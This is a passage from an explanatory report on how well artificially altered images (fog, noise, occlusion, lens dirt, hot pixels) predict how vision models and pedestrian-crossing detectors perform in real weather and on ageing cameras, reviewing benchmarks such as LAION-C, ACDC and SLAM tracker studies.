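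| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with shapes | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | Covers the picture with small pieces of other photographs | 35.7% | 53.4% |

The best single model averaged 67.5% over the six distortions. The best human score on each distortion averaged 55.2%, and the average across all people was 47.0%. In earlier studies, people had clearly outperformed models on distorted images.

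The models may not recognise covered objects better than people do. At the highest severity, the stickers hide 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models guess from the remaining background, for example guessing a boat when they see water. A crossing camera would gain little from such clues, because the street looks the same whether or not someone is on it. The models and people also made mistakes on different pictures, which suggests that they rely on different features.

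Li and colleagues give two further reasons for thinking that LAION-C is newer to web-trained models than ImageNet-C. Models perform worse on it, and its images are further from LAION-400M on a standard measure of image features (about 70, against 40 for ImageNet-C). Neither reason is conclusive, because covering most of an object would make a picture harder to recognise, and could change its features, even if the model had often seen such pictures.

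LAION-C changes some rankings. Across 40 models, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.66 (Kendall's tau), so they order roughly one pair of models in six differently. A buyer could therefore choose a different product depending on which benchmark they relied on. LAION-C doesn't show which choice would be better for a street, where mosaics and vertical lines like those in the test are unlikely to appear.

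### Vision-language models

Some newer systems use a vision-language model, which takes an image and a written question and answers in words. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 such models with publicly available weights under 49 alterations. Forty-two of the alterations had three levels of severity, and the other seven, such as turning the picture upside down, were either on or off, which made 133 settings in total. The questions came from MMBench, where the answer usually depends on the picture, and MMMU-Pro, which needs more specialist knowledge and reasoning.

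The alterations that look worst to a person often did less harm than milder-looking ones. On MMBench, mild glass blur, which leaves the picture still recognisable, lowered the models' accuracy by 8.1 percentage points on average. The strongest JPEG compression lowered accuracy by less than one point for two of the four model families. The largest loss came from upsampling, which changes the picture's resolution and can introduce errors when software fills in new pixels. At its strongest, it lowered accuracy by between 26 and 34 points, depending on the model. Resizing software could cause such an effect as well as a camera, so a town might test for it before installing a replacement camera with a different resolution.

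Higher severity did not always cause a larger loss of accuracy either. Eight of the nine models in the main comparison lost more accuracy to mild glass blur than to medium. Over all graded alterations, the loss did not grow steadily with severity in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. The MMMU-Pro figure probably overstates the problem, because Saxena and colleagues used only 532 of its questions and counted any reversal, so a single answer could create one. The glass blur result is stronger because it appears in nearly every model.

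Without any image, the models' accuracy fell by 47 points on MMBench but by only 12 on MMMU-Pro. If a model can answer many questions without the image, damaging the image can lower its accuracy only slightly, so a small drop doesn't show that its vision is robust. Testers can guard against this error by including blank images.

An average over many alterations can hide a severe weakness. On MMBench, Molmo2-8B lost at most one point under 90% of the mild alterations, the best result of the nine models, but it also had the largest single loss, 33.9 points under upsampling. Saxena and colleagues therefore report the worst loss and the share of settings with a large loss alongside the average.

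### What controlled alteration does well

Because the same people appear with and without the artificial fog, any extra misses must come from the fog. Using the same scenes also makes the test more precise. Suppose a detector misses 20 of 1,000 pedestrians in clear images and 50 of them in artificial fog. The tester can see which people the detector missed only in fog, perhaps 35, and which it missed only in the clear images, perhaps 5. The increase of 3 percentage points in the miss rate then has a standard error of about 0.6 points. With different pedestrians in the two sets, the standard error would be about 0.8 points, and the tester would need roughly 70% more pedestrians in each set to reach the same precision.

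Altering existing recordings makes tests easy to produce and repeat. Robo3D's programs turned about 4,000 labelled lidar scans into nearly 98,000 altered ones without any new recording. A town can run the same altered footage through the detector after every software update and see at once whether the update made it worse in fog.

Finally, a tester can increase an alteration in small steps to find where the system stops being good enough. Suppose the town accepts a miss rate of up to 5%, and the detector exceeds that limit when the fog density β reaches 0.03 per metre. At that density, about 5% of the light from an object 100 metres away reaches the camera, which is how meteorologists define a visibility of 100 metres. The town could add a visibility sensor and give pedestrians more time whenever visibility drops below 100 metres. This threshold is useful only if the artificial fog affects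 the detector much as real fog does.

### The choices behind a score

*Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) argues that estimates of robustness vary a lot with the choice of alterations, and that many alterations overlap, meaning that models that resist one also tend to resist the other. Three of ImageNet-C's 15 alterations are kinds of noise, and together they make up a fifth of the final score. ResNet-50's corruption errors on the three were almost the same (80%, 82% and 83%). The 15 do not include rain or glare from a low sun. Kar and colleagues acknowledge that their own set of alterations is neither complete nor balanced.

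The severity scale also differs from test to test. Kar and colleagues set their levels so that the altered images are, on average, as similar to the originals as ImageNet-C's are. Li and colleagues made the highest level so hard that either people or a standard model could only guess. "Severity 3" therefore doesn't correspond to any fixed condition on the street. Physical units are better. For example, Michaelis and colleagues also used Foggy Cityscapes, street scenes with artificial fog at attenuation coefficients (β) of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre, which a town could compare with its own visibility records.

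Even the choice of reference model can change which product wins, as the invented error rates below show, although Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any reference will do. Later benchmarks have picked their own.

| | Fog | Noise | Mean CE with reference 1 | Mean CE with reference 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 20% | 40% | 45.0% | 52.5% |
| Product B | 30% | 28% | 47.5% | 46.8% |
| Reference 1 | 50% | 80% | | |
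| Reference 2 | 80% | 50% | | |

Product A scores better with the first reference and product B with the second, although neither product has changed. Publishing the raw error rates avoids this dependence on the reference.

Most of these scores also give every severity the same weight. Suppose a detector misses 2%, 4%, 8%, 16% and 40% of pedestrians at the five severities of fog, from mildest to thickest. The plain average is 14%. But if 60%, 25%, 10%, 4% and 1% of the pedestrians who cross in fog do so at those severities, the detector misses about 4% of them. To weight the score this way, the town has to know which severity matches a real foggy morning at its crossing.

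## Do perturbation scores predict performance in real conditions?

Researchers test whether artificial fog can stand in for real fog by running the same models on both and comparing the scores. Most report a correlation coefficient, r. It is 1 if the two sets of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and negative if models that do well on one test tend to do badly on the other.

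Two sets of scores can correlate perfectly and still differ. Suppose three detectors miss 4%, 6% and 8% of pedestrians in artificial fog and 12%, 18% and 24% in real fog. The correlation is 1, and the artificial test ranks the detectors correctly. But a town that accepts a miss rate of up to 10% would approve all three based on the artificial test, and all three would exceed that limit in real fog.

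### Robustness beyond ordinary accuracy

Better models tend to do better on every test, so two scores can correlate simply because some models are better all round. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced a measure that removes this effect. They ran 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 test conditions. For each shifted test, they fitted a curve β through the results of standard models, which gives the accuracy one would expect on the shifted test from a model's accuracy on the ordinary one. The effective robustness of a model f is the amount by which it beats that expectation:

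ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test, and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted test. The accuracies in this example come from Taori and colleagues, but the expected values are invented.

| | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Expected shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 75% | 68% | +7 points |
| Model B | 90% | 76% | 80% | −4 points |

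Model A is more robust for its level of ordinary accuracy, but model B makes slightly fewer mistakes on the shifted test, which matters more to a buyer. Effective robustness is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a training method does more than make models better in general.

A method can raise effective robustness while making a model less accurate on shifted data. Taori and colleagues tested models trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image computed to fool a model. On one set of video frames, these models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But those built on ResNet-50, a common design, were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than ResNet-50 models without this training.

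To test real shifts, Taori and colleagues used collections of unaltered pictures. One was ImageNetV2, which other researchers had built by repeating the procedure used to collect ImageNet's test photographs. Others showed objects in unusual settings or contained neighbouring frames of a video. Taori and colleagues checked whether models with high effective robustness on altered images also had it on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for the average over many corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. Knowing that training had made a model resist artificial noise and blur therefore gave little indication of how it would handle new photographs.

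Some single alterations, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted results on new collections better than most others did. But training on these alterations gave models little effective robustness on the new collections, so the relationship was probably not causal. Training on much larger image collections helped most consistently, though not always, and at best narrowed the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. One method based on altered images, the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix, did transfer to one collection, of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, where it had an effective robustness of 11.2 points.

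These results are strong evidence that robustness is not a single general quality that any set of altered images can measure. They are weaker evidence about whether synthetic weather tests predict performance in real weather, because ImageNetV2 consists of ordinary photographs, and nobody designed artificial fog or noise to imitate how one collection of ordinary photographs differs from another.

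### When ordinary accuracy predicts the result

The curve β works because a model's accuracy on one set of images often predicts its accuracy on another well. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to large neural networks, and plotted their accuracy on shifted data against their accuracy on ordinary data. The points often lay close to a line. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in accuracy on shifted data that the line explains.

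| Ordinary data | Shifted data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | A newly collected version | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored by the worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras at new places, models pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
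| Wildlife cameras | Cameras at new places, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |

The lines are straight only after a change of scale. Miller and colleagues convert each accuracy with the probit function Φ⁻¹, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. In a simple theoretical model with two classes of points, each spread evenly around its centre, they proved that

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α / γ) × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy)

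where α is the factor by which the shift changes the distance of the centres from the midpoint between them, and γ is the factor by which it changes the spread of the points. The shift may also move the centres in a random direction, which matters less and less as the number of input dimensions grows.

With α / γ = 0.7, models with ordinary accuracies of 90%, 95% and 99% would score about 82%, 88% and 95% on the shifted data. With α / γ = 0.5, they would score about 74%, 79% and 88%. The models stay in the same order under both shifts, but the best model would get about 5% of images wrong under the first and 12% under the second. A tester can't predict which error rate to expect from ordinary accuracy alone, and would have to run at least a few models on real shifted data to fit the line.

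A perturbation test should therefore predict real performance better than the simplest predictor, the score on unaltered images. If a supplier's ordinary test already ranks three detectors in the order of their winter performance, testing them in artificial snow does not help in choosing between them.

Ordinary scores are least useful in the exceptions. Miller and colleagues also tested models that look for tumours in tissue images, using slides from a hospital that was not in the training data. Staining and imaging procedures differed between the hospitals. Among models with about 95% ordinary accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The wildlife cameras are more like the crossing camera, since they stand outdoors and each has its own angle, light and background. For models trained only on the wildlife pictures, the line explained just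 over half of the variation.

Gaussian noise is another exception, and Miller and colleagues found a likely reason. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to vary together, whereas ordinary Gaussian noise changes each pixel independently. When the researchers made the noise vary across pixels in the same pattern as the photographs, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. Noise that is easy to program can therefore reveal differences between models that their ordinary accuracy does not predict. Whether a real camera would reveal the same differences depends on how its noise varies across pixels.

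### Choosing the alterations

If an average over many alterations predicts real-world performance poorly, a better selection of alterations might help. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) measured how much each pair of 40 alterations overlapped. For each pair, they trained one copy of a network on each alteration. The more each copy's training helped it with the other alteration, the greater the overlap. They then used a clustering program to sort the 40 alterations into six groups, including blurs, changes of lighting and distortions of colour.

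They built thousands of benchmarks by drawing alterations at random from these groups. For 21 classifiers, they compared the average drop in accuracy on each benchmark with the drop on five collections of unaltered pictures, including ImageNetV2. The mean correlation with the real collections was 0.668 for benchmarks with six alterations from only two groups, 0.716 for those with one from each of the six groups, and 0.748 for those with three from each. For ImageNet-C, it was 0.702. When the researchers spread the alterations in 12-item benchmarks less and less evenly across the groups, the correlation fell from 0.740 to 0.680.

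A tester can therefore improve a benchmark with almost no extra work by covering different kinds of change, instead of adding a fourth type of noise to three existing ones. But the improvement is modest and did not hold for every dataset. The correlation with ImageNetV2 results was 0.857 for ImageNet-C and averaged 0.785 for the new benchmarks.

The correlation of 0.857 is far higher than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found between results on corruptions and on the same ImageNetV2. This is probably largely because the two teams correlated different measures. Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy, which tends to be smaller for better models on both tests. Their classifiers ranged from the small ResNet-18 to a far larger network pretrained on extra images. Taori and colleagues first subtracted what ordinary accuracy would predict, and found little relationship in what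 remained. The teams also used different models and alterations, which may have contributed to the difference.

### Artificial and real weather on the same models

Neither team tested real weather. Doing so requires labelled images of bad conditions, and Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) collected 4,006 of them in *ACDC*, with about 1,000 each for fog, night, rain and snow. They recorded the images while driving in Switzerland, with only one of these conditions in each recording, so the foggy images show daytime without rain or snow. They then drove the same routes in clear daytime weather and used satellite positions to match each adverse image with a clear one.

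Annotators first labelled only what was certain in the bad-weather image, then used the clear image and the original video to label what the fog or darkness hid. Labelling took 3.3 hours per image on average, or about 13,000 hours for the whole set. A model trained on the Cityscapes street scenes scored a mean intersection over union of only 38.0% on ACDC.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, used ACDC to test whether synthetic corruptions can stand in for real ones. They scored segmentation models, which label every pixel, on the real ACDC images and on Cityscapes images altered with the 15 ImageNet-C programs at severity 3. The models had been trained on Cityscapes. They list 26 combinations of architecture and image-processing network for this data set. The last column below roughly converts each correlation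 into the share of model pairs that the artificial test would put in the wrong order, assuming normally distributed scores. Guessing would get 50% wrong.

| Artificial alteration | Real images | Correlation | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 23% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 17% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 26% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 39% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 41% |

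Artificial snow ranked the models fairly well, but artificial fog was not much better than guessing. With 26 models, each correlation is uncertain. Treating the models as a random sample gives 95% intervals of about 0.72 to 0.94 for snow and −0.04 to 0.65 for fog. These intervals don't overlap, so the difference is probably real.

The result for night is poor because the brightness program makes pictures lighter, while streets at night are dark, with bright patches around lamps and headlights. The result for fog is more instructive because the program is designed to imitate fog, but it doesn't account for distance. The depth-based fog of Kar and colleagues might do better, but Agnihotri and colleagues left that comparison to future work.

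Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog much better than artificial fog did, although it is just a semi-transparent picture of ice laid over the scene. The artificial snow also looks different from real snow. So a tester can't judge by eye how well a perturbation stands in for real weather. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that count people in crowds, comes closer to an objective check. It adjusts its artificial rain and snow until selected image statistics fall within the range found in real weather photographs. But it states that this does not show whether models would rank the same way in real weather. To find that out, a tester would have to compare the models' results on artificial and real weather.

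### Can altered images replace recordings?

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the correlation of 0.759 that "we do not need to go into the wild" to capture images of changed conditions, but a claim this broad does not follow from their data. Elsewhere they limit it to comparisons between models and warn that some alterations are poor proxies.

A correlation between scores on altered and real images does not give a model's error rate in real weather. Suppose a supplier tested many models on both kinds of image and fitted a line to predict a new model's real-image score from its altered-image score. With a correlation of 0.759, the typical prediction error would be about 65% of the spread in the models' real-image scores. If those scores typically differed from their average by 6 points, the predictions would typically be off by about 4 points. The supplier would also need the real images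 to fit the line.

General ability may also account for much of the correlation. The models range from U-Net (2015) to InternImage (2023), and newer designs tend to do better on everything. Agnihotri and colleagues correlated the raw scores, without the subtraction that Taori and colleagues recommend. Scores on unaltered Cityscapes images might therefore predict the ACDC ranking almost as well as scores on altered images do. But general ability can't explain all of the correlation, because artificial fog should then have been about as good a predictor as artificial snow.

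The correlation is less reassuring for a buyer, who usually compares products that are close in quality. If the models range from very old to very new, the correlation can be high even if the test orders the five best almost at random, and the town would be choosing among those five.

The real images also cover only some of the conditions in which the crossing camera will operate. ACDC has no separate category for low sun, dirty lenses or worn parts. Sakaridis and colleagues deliberately kept only the parts of their recordings with intense bad weather and weighted the four conditions equally, so even an exact prediction of the ACDC score would not predict performance in an average winter.

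Finally, the comparison covers segmentation, while the crossing camera detects objects. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same group, covers 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors and repeats the claim that altered images can serve as a proxy for real conditions. But it tests the detectors only on altered images, so it doesn't show whether the claim holds for them.

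Together, these objections limit the usefulness of the average score. It can show that a model from 2015 is likely to do worse in bad weather than one from 2023, but it is a poor basis for choosing between current products for use in a foggy valley.

### Errors that build up over time

A segmentation model treats each image separately, so a mistake in one frame does not affect the next. Other systems are stateful: they carry information from one frame to the next. In simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), for example, a car or robot can work out its position from changes in its camera view while it builds a map of its surroundings. Small errors add up. If a robot misjudges its heading by one degree and then travels a kilometre in a straight line, it ends up about 17 metres from its estimated position.

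Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026), in *Failure or Drift?*, compared three such trackers. ORB-SLAM2 follows distinctive points, such as the corners of windows. DPVO uses a neural network to follow small patches of the image and corrects its estimates over a short stretch of recent frames. DROID-SLAM uses a network to match whole images and can correct the entire path. They altered one recorded drive from KITTI, a standard collection of driving data, in 115 ways. They measured error as the root mean square distance between the estimated and true positions, after shifting, rotating and scaling the estimated path to fit the true one as closely as possible.

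The type of alteration determined which neural tracker looked better.

| Type of alteration | Settings with results for both | Smaller error |
|---|---|---|
| Simple image changes, such as noise, blur and brightness | 43 | DPVO in 30 |
| Changes that use depth or scene structure, such as fog, rain and low light | 33 | DROID-SLAM in 33 |
| Combinations, such as rain with altered contrast | 15 | DROID-SLAM in 14 |

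An engineer who ran only the simple tests would probably choose DPVO, and one who ran only the depth-based tests would choose DROID-SLAM. This may be because depth-based fog hides distant objects but leaves near ones visible, which changes the parts of the scene a tracker can use. DROID-SLAM matches more of the image and corrects the whole path, so it may cope better when some regions disappear. Thomas and colleagues did not test the components separately, and they offer this explanation only as plausible. Each setting was also run only once, on the same drive, so 33 wins out of 33 are far weaker evidence than wins on 33 different roads would be.

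To see which ranking holds in reality, Thomas and colleagues matched three recordings from *4Seasons* (Wenzel, Wang and colleagues, 2020) with their combined alterations. The dataset covers more than 350 kilometres of driving in nine environments, in different seasons and weather and by day and night, with reference positions accurate to within centimetres.

| Artificial condition | Real recording | Better tracker, artificial | Better tracker, real |
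|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and contrast | Rainy afternoon | DROID-SLAM by 17.96 m | DROID-SLAM by 16.40 m |
| Fog and contrast | Winter morning | DROID-SLAM by 2.27 m | DROID-SLAM by 5.15 m |
| Brightness and contrast | Cloudy evening | DROID-SLAM by 5.51 m | DPVO by 10.85 m |

The tracker that did best in the artificial tests also did best in real rain and winter conditions, but not in the evening. Thomas and colleagues suggest that changing overall brightness and contrast leaves out headlights, uneven lighting, automatic exposure, and the blur and noise of a real camera in poor light.

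Getting two of three conditions right is weak evidence either way, because guessing at random between two trackers would do at least that well half the time. The real recordings also come from different routes than the altered KITTI drive. Even on unaltered KITTI drives, DPVO was substantially better on one route and DROID-SLAM on another, so the change of route could have caused the reversal as easily as the evening light.

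A more elaborate alteration was not always a better proxy in these results. The simple brightness and contrast changes, applied separately, favoured DPVO at every severity tested, and DPVO was the better tracker on the real evening drive. Only combining them favoured DROID-SLAM. A stronger test would alter a clear recording of one route and compare it with a real recording of the same route in rain or at dusk. *4Seasons* (2023), a later benchmark, makes this kind of comparison possible because it includes repeated drives along the same routes in different conditions.

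The severity scale was also unreliable. As the depth-based rain increased from its mildest to its heaviest setting, DROID-SLAM's error fell from 111.9 to 87.9 metres. This happened because the heavier rain changed which features the tracker used and the optimisation happened to settle on a different path, not because tracking became easier.

### Open failure and silent drift

The trackers also failed in different ways. ORB-SLAM2 often returned no usable path. It completed 37 of 63 attempts with simple alterations, 15 of 23 with depth-based ones and 10 of 15 with combinations. It never succeeded with Gaussian noise, impulse noise or snow. The two neural trackers returned a path every time, but under the depth-based and combined alterations the path was often wrong by more than 100 metres.

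When ORB-SLAM2 stops, the car can detect that it has lost its position and switch to another sensor or slow down. DPVO and DROID-SLAM drift without signaling an error, which is more dangerous if the rest of the car treats their output as correct. An estimated path can be far off overall even when it is smooth and its frame-to-frame movements look right.

A single average error would hide this difference. If a tester averages only over completed runs, a tracker's score can improve when it fails to complete the hardest drives. Thomas and colleagues therefore report the share of completed runs first and the size of the error separately.

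The same distinction applies to the crossing camera. If its software follows each pedestrian from frame to frame, one missed frame may do no harm, because the software retains the earlier detections. But if fog hides a slow walker for several seconds, the software may delete that person's track and let the traffic go. Two detectors with the same miss rate on separate images could therefore differ in safety, if one misses scattered frames and the other misses many in a row. A test on independently altered photographs can't reveal this difference, so the town needs continuous video in which the fog changes as smoothly as real fog does. The town should also record whether the system reports that its view is blocked or reports an empty road.

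### Artificial weather as a controlled experiment

Artificial scenes are useful for testing how bad weather affects a detector, even if nobody has shown that they predict real miss rates. In *Beyond Clear Skies*, Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026) studied camera-based detection of drones over cities. They re-rendered 15 sequences from an earlier computer-generated collection with different seasons and weather. The new collection has 55,187 images. The drone, its path and the camera position stayed the same, so any change in the results came from the rendered conditions.

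For standard detectors not trained on the new weather images, snow raised the miss rate by 15.8 percentage points and fog by 12.7, compared with clear versions of the same scenes. The share of false alarms among the detections hardly changed. Falling leaves mainly caused more false alarms. A supplier can use such results to decide whether to make the detector better at finding drones that snow has made faint or at ignoring moving clutter such as leaves.

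Lenhard and colleagues also added the weather images to the training data and tested the new detectors on real footage. This included two urban sites that they filmed from the same camera positions in summer and winter. For these sites, they used a detector designed to find drones that blend into the background.

| Real footage | Miss rate without weather images | Miss rate with them | False alarms without | False alarms with |
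|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1, summer | 31.3% | 32.6% | 8.3% | 0.4% |
| Site 1, winter | 20.8% | 16.4% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Site 2, summer | 7.6% | 6.1% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Site 2, winter | 2.5% | 2.8% | 5.4% | 0.6% |

The share of detections that were false alarms fell in all four recordings, but misses fell clearly in only two and rose slightly in the other two. Results on public data were also mixed. On one dataset, the average precision of seven standard detectors rose by a mean of 12.7 points, but their miss rates barely changed. On another, their miss rates fell by a mean of 4.4 points, but the share of false alarms rose for six of the seven.

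Some of these gains could have come from having more training images, whatever the images showed. To check, the team replaced some of the older artificial images with weather images and kept the total the same. The weather images still helped on the team's own recordings, but not consistently on the larger public collections. A supplier would therefore do better to add weather images to a varied training set than to replace part of the set with them.

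In the real footage, the detector missed fewer drones in winter than in summer at both sites. Trees stood behind the drones, and bare branches probably hide a drone less well than leaves do. This doesn't contradict the rendered snow tests, because the real recordings covered seasonal changes but very little visible rain, snow or fog, as Lenhard and colleagues acknowledge. Their results show that artificial weather can be useful training material, but not that the 15.8-point increase in misses in rendered snow would also occur in a real snowstorm.

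### What a town can ask of a proxy

The studies seem to disagree partly because they measure different things. A score averaged over many perturbations is a better predictor than a score on a single one, because each system's quirks partly cancel out, leaving its general ability. But the average can hide a weakness in the condition that matters most to a particular town, such as fog for a town in a valley.

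Ranking models is easier than predicting their miss rates, and ranking very different models is easier than ranking similar ones. A supplier could reasonably use altered images to discard the weakest of 20 designs. Before using them to choose between the last two, it should have evidence from several detectors that they rank in the same order under that particular alteration as under the real condition. To predict the miss rate itself, it needs real recordings of that condition.

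Altered images can also help testers decide what to record. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, using 44 classifiers and real photographs of images shown on a screen or printed on paper. For each classifier, they applied nine alterations at two severities to the images it had recognised in their original form. They then ranked those images from lowest to highest by the average probability the classifier gave to the right answer after alteration.

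If a tester could photograph only the top 20% of images ranked by perturbation score, these would include 67% of the failures under mild screen conditions and 45% under mild print conditions. A random 20% would contain about 20% of the failures, and the top 20% ranked by the classifier's confidence on the original images would contain 58% and 36%. Most of the advantage disappeared when Wei and colleagues gave an image the score of another image of the same class, which shows that the benefit depended on how each particular image responded.

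Under the most extreme print conditions, the ranking was close to chance. Even an accurate ranking would have been of little use there, because so many images failed that almost any selection would have included plenty of failures.

The town could use the method to plan its first winter of recording. If tests with artificial fog and blur show that the detector's confidence is lowest for small children in dark coats at the far kerb, the team can film volunteers in those positions first. It must keep this footage out of the sample it uses to estimate the miss rate, because scenes chosen for being likely to make the detector fail will make the rate look too high. That sample needs pedestrians chosen without regard to how hard they are to detect.

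## Experiments on real cameras and sensors

A tester can change the light, the lens or the sensor itself and record the result, rather than alter old footage or wait for winter. The tester still controls the change, and the recording reflects the information that a camera loses as it takes a picture. If low sun saturates part of the sensor, every pixel there has the same maximum value, and no later software can recover a pedestrian from that part of the image. A program that brightens a well-exposed photograph starts from an image that still contains the pedestrian.

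### Dirt, haze and movement

Fine scratches and haze on a lens scatter light across the whole picture. If the scattered light adds an amount V everywhere, the contrast between a pedestrian of brightness P and a background of brightness B is

(B − P) / (B + P + 2V)

Suppose B is 100 and P is 40, so the contrast through a clean lens is 43%. Under an overcast sky, the haze might add 10 units to each, which would reduce the contrast to 38%. With low sun shining into the lens, it might add 300 to each, which would reduce the contrast to 8%. A town that tested the worn lens on a cloudy day would therefore conclude that the wear does almost no harm.

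The effect of dust also depends on the light. Jöchl and Uhl (2025), in *Temporal Image Forensics*, a review of how cameras age, explain that dust can settle in front of the sensor when someone changes the lens, and that it accumulates until someone cleans it off. A speck of diameter D at a distance t from the sensor casts a spot of diameter

S = D f / (f − t) + a t / (f − t)

where f is the focal length and a is the diameter of the lens opening. Take a speck 0.05 mm wide, 1 mm from the sensor, with a focal length of 8 mm. In bright sun, the camera might narrow the opening to 0.5 mm. The spot is then 0.13 mm wide, and the speck blocks about 64% of the light at its centre. At night, with an opening of 4 mm, the spot is 0.63 mm wide but only about 1% darker than its surroundings. A night test would miss this fault.

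When a knock shifts a camera's mounting, the software miscalculates where objects are. If the camera turns by one degree, a pedestrian 30 metres away appears about half a metre to the side, so the software could locate someone on the pavement who is actually in the road.

Like fog, dirt on a lidar's window weakens the light on the way out and again on the way back. If the window lets through 80% of the light, 64% of the original signal remains. The return from a large surface weakens with the square of its distance, so in clear air the lidar's maximum range falls to about 80% of its original value. A test with nearby objects might show no loss.

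### Counting defective pixels

Dirt builds up on a lens at a rate that depends on the site and on how often someone cleans it. Defective pixels accumulate more steadily, and researchers have measured them for years. The most common defect is a hot pixel, which produces a signal even in darkness. The signal grows with exposure time, so hot pixels are most visible in long exposures at night.

Meneses (2021), in *What Creates Noticeable Defects on Digital Imagers?*, reports on more than 30 cameras that a Canadian research group tested over about 15 years. The group takes photos in darkness at a series of exposure times and fits a line to each pixel's brightness against exposure time. A pixel is hot if its line has a slope clearly above zero. A town could repeat this test every year with little more than a lens cap, if the camera allows manual exposure.

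According to Jöchl and Uhl's review, hot pixels appear suddenly, stay for the life of the sensor, and increase in number at a steady rate. Chapman, Thomas and colleagues (2013), in *Empirical formula for rates of hot pixel defects*, related that rate to the size of the pixels and the ISO setting, which controls how much the camera amplifies the signal. For the common CMOS type of sensor, a later version of the formula is

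D = 0.105 × S^(−3.03) × ISO^0.506

where D is the number of new defects per year per square millimetre and S is the pixel width in micrometres. Suppose the crossing camera has two million pixels, each 3 micrometres wide, and uses ISO 1600 at night. Its sensor covers 18 square millimetres, so the formula predicts about 3 new hot pixels a year, or 14 over the five-year contract. If the successor camera has a sensor of the same area with pixels half as wide, the prediction is 23 a year.

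These predictions are rough. Chapman, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Hot Pixel Characteristics for 7 to 1.3 micron Pixels*, extended the measurements to phone cameras, but none of the 13 camera models that Meneses lists has pixels between 1.6 and 4.2 micrometres wide, the range that includes the crossing camera. Jöchl and Uhl checked the formula on eight cameras over about 17 months and found only partial agreement. One camera developed defects at three to five times the predicted rate. Two others showed no new defects at ISO 3200, probably because their software hid them.

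A single defect can damage several pixels in the image, because each pixel usually records only one colour and the camera fills in the other two from its neighbours. Compression can spread the error further. Chapman, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Image degradation from hot pixel defects with pixel size shrinkage*, found that two defects within a square of 5 × 5 pixels can damage a block of 16 × 16. In a 20-megapixel camera, 128 hot pixels give a 4% chance of such a pair. With pixels 4 micrometres wide, they expect 128 defects after 3.2 years at ISO 3200 and after 1.4 years at ISO 6400. By their own formula, however, doubling the ISO should only reduce 3.2 years to about 2.3.

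A damaged block could hide much of a distant child who is only 30 pixels tall, but only if the child's image falls on that block. For a camera with 14 hot pixels, this is probably a smaller danger than dirt. These studies counted defects and judged image quality, but did not measure how many pedestrians a detector misses. Engineers can also simulate such defects, as in *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025).

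### Why heat does not speed up this kind of ageing

Heating a sensor, a common way to make components age faster, can remove hot pixels and so make an old sensor look younger. In one experiment that Jöchl and Uhl describe, 24 hours at 110 °C removed nearly all the defects. In another, storage at 180 °C for several weeks prevented large defects from forming but produced more small ones. During operation, existing hot pixels usually get brighter as the sensor warms, so the town should also test the camera on a hot night.

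Radiation is a better way to speed up the process. Neutrons from cosmic rays appear to cause most large defects. These neutrons are about ten times as dense at a mountain laboratory 3,450 metres up as at sea level, and about a hundred times as dense on an aeroplane. The number of defects rose accordingly. Keeping sensors underground greatly reduced large defects but hardly affected small ones, so the small ones probably have another cause.

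Jöchl and Uhl flew fingerprint sensors on aeroplanes for 127 days and found no pixel defects afterwards. If the sensors were in the air the whole time, they received about the same neutron dose as in 35 years at sea level. The sensors may resist neutron damage, or they may mask it. The experiment tested only one cause of ageing, neutron radiation, and did not cover scratches, salt or loose screws.

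### Photographing known pictures again

The largest controlled experiments on cameras concern light and exposure. For *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) created ImageNet-ES by showing 2,000 ImageNet photographs on a screen in a dark room and photographing the screen. The new images could reuse the original labels.

They switched the ceiling lamps on or off and varied the ISO, shutter speed and aperture. For the 1,000 test pictures, they used 27 manual combinations and five automatic exposures under each lighting condition. For the other 1,000 pictures, meant for training and tuning, they used 64 manual combinations. The collection has 202,000 images. The table gives the accuracy of five classifiers on the test pictures.

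| Classifier | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | Average manual setting | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
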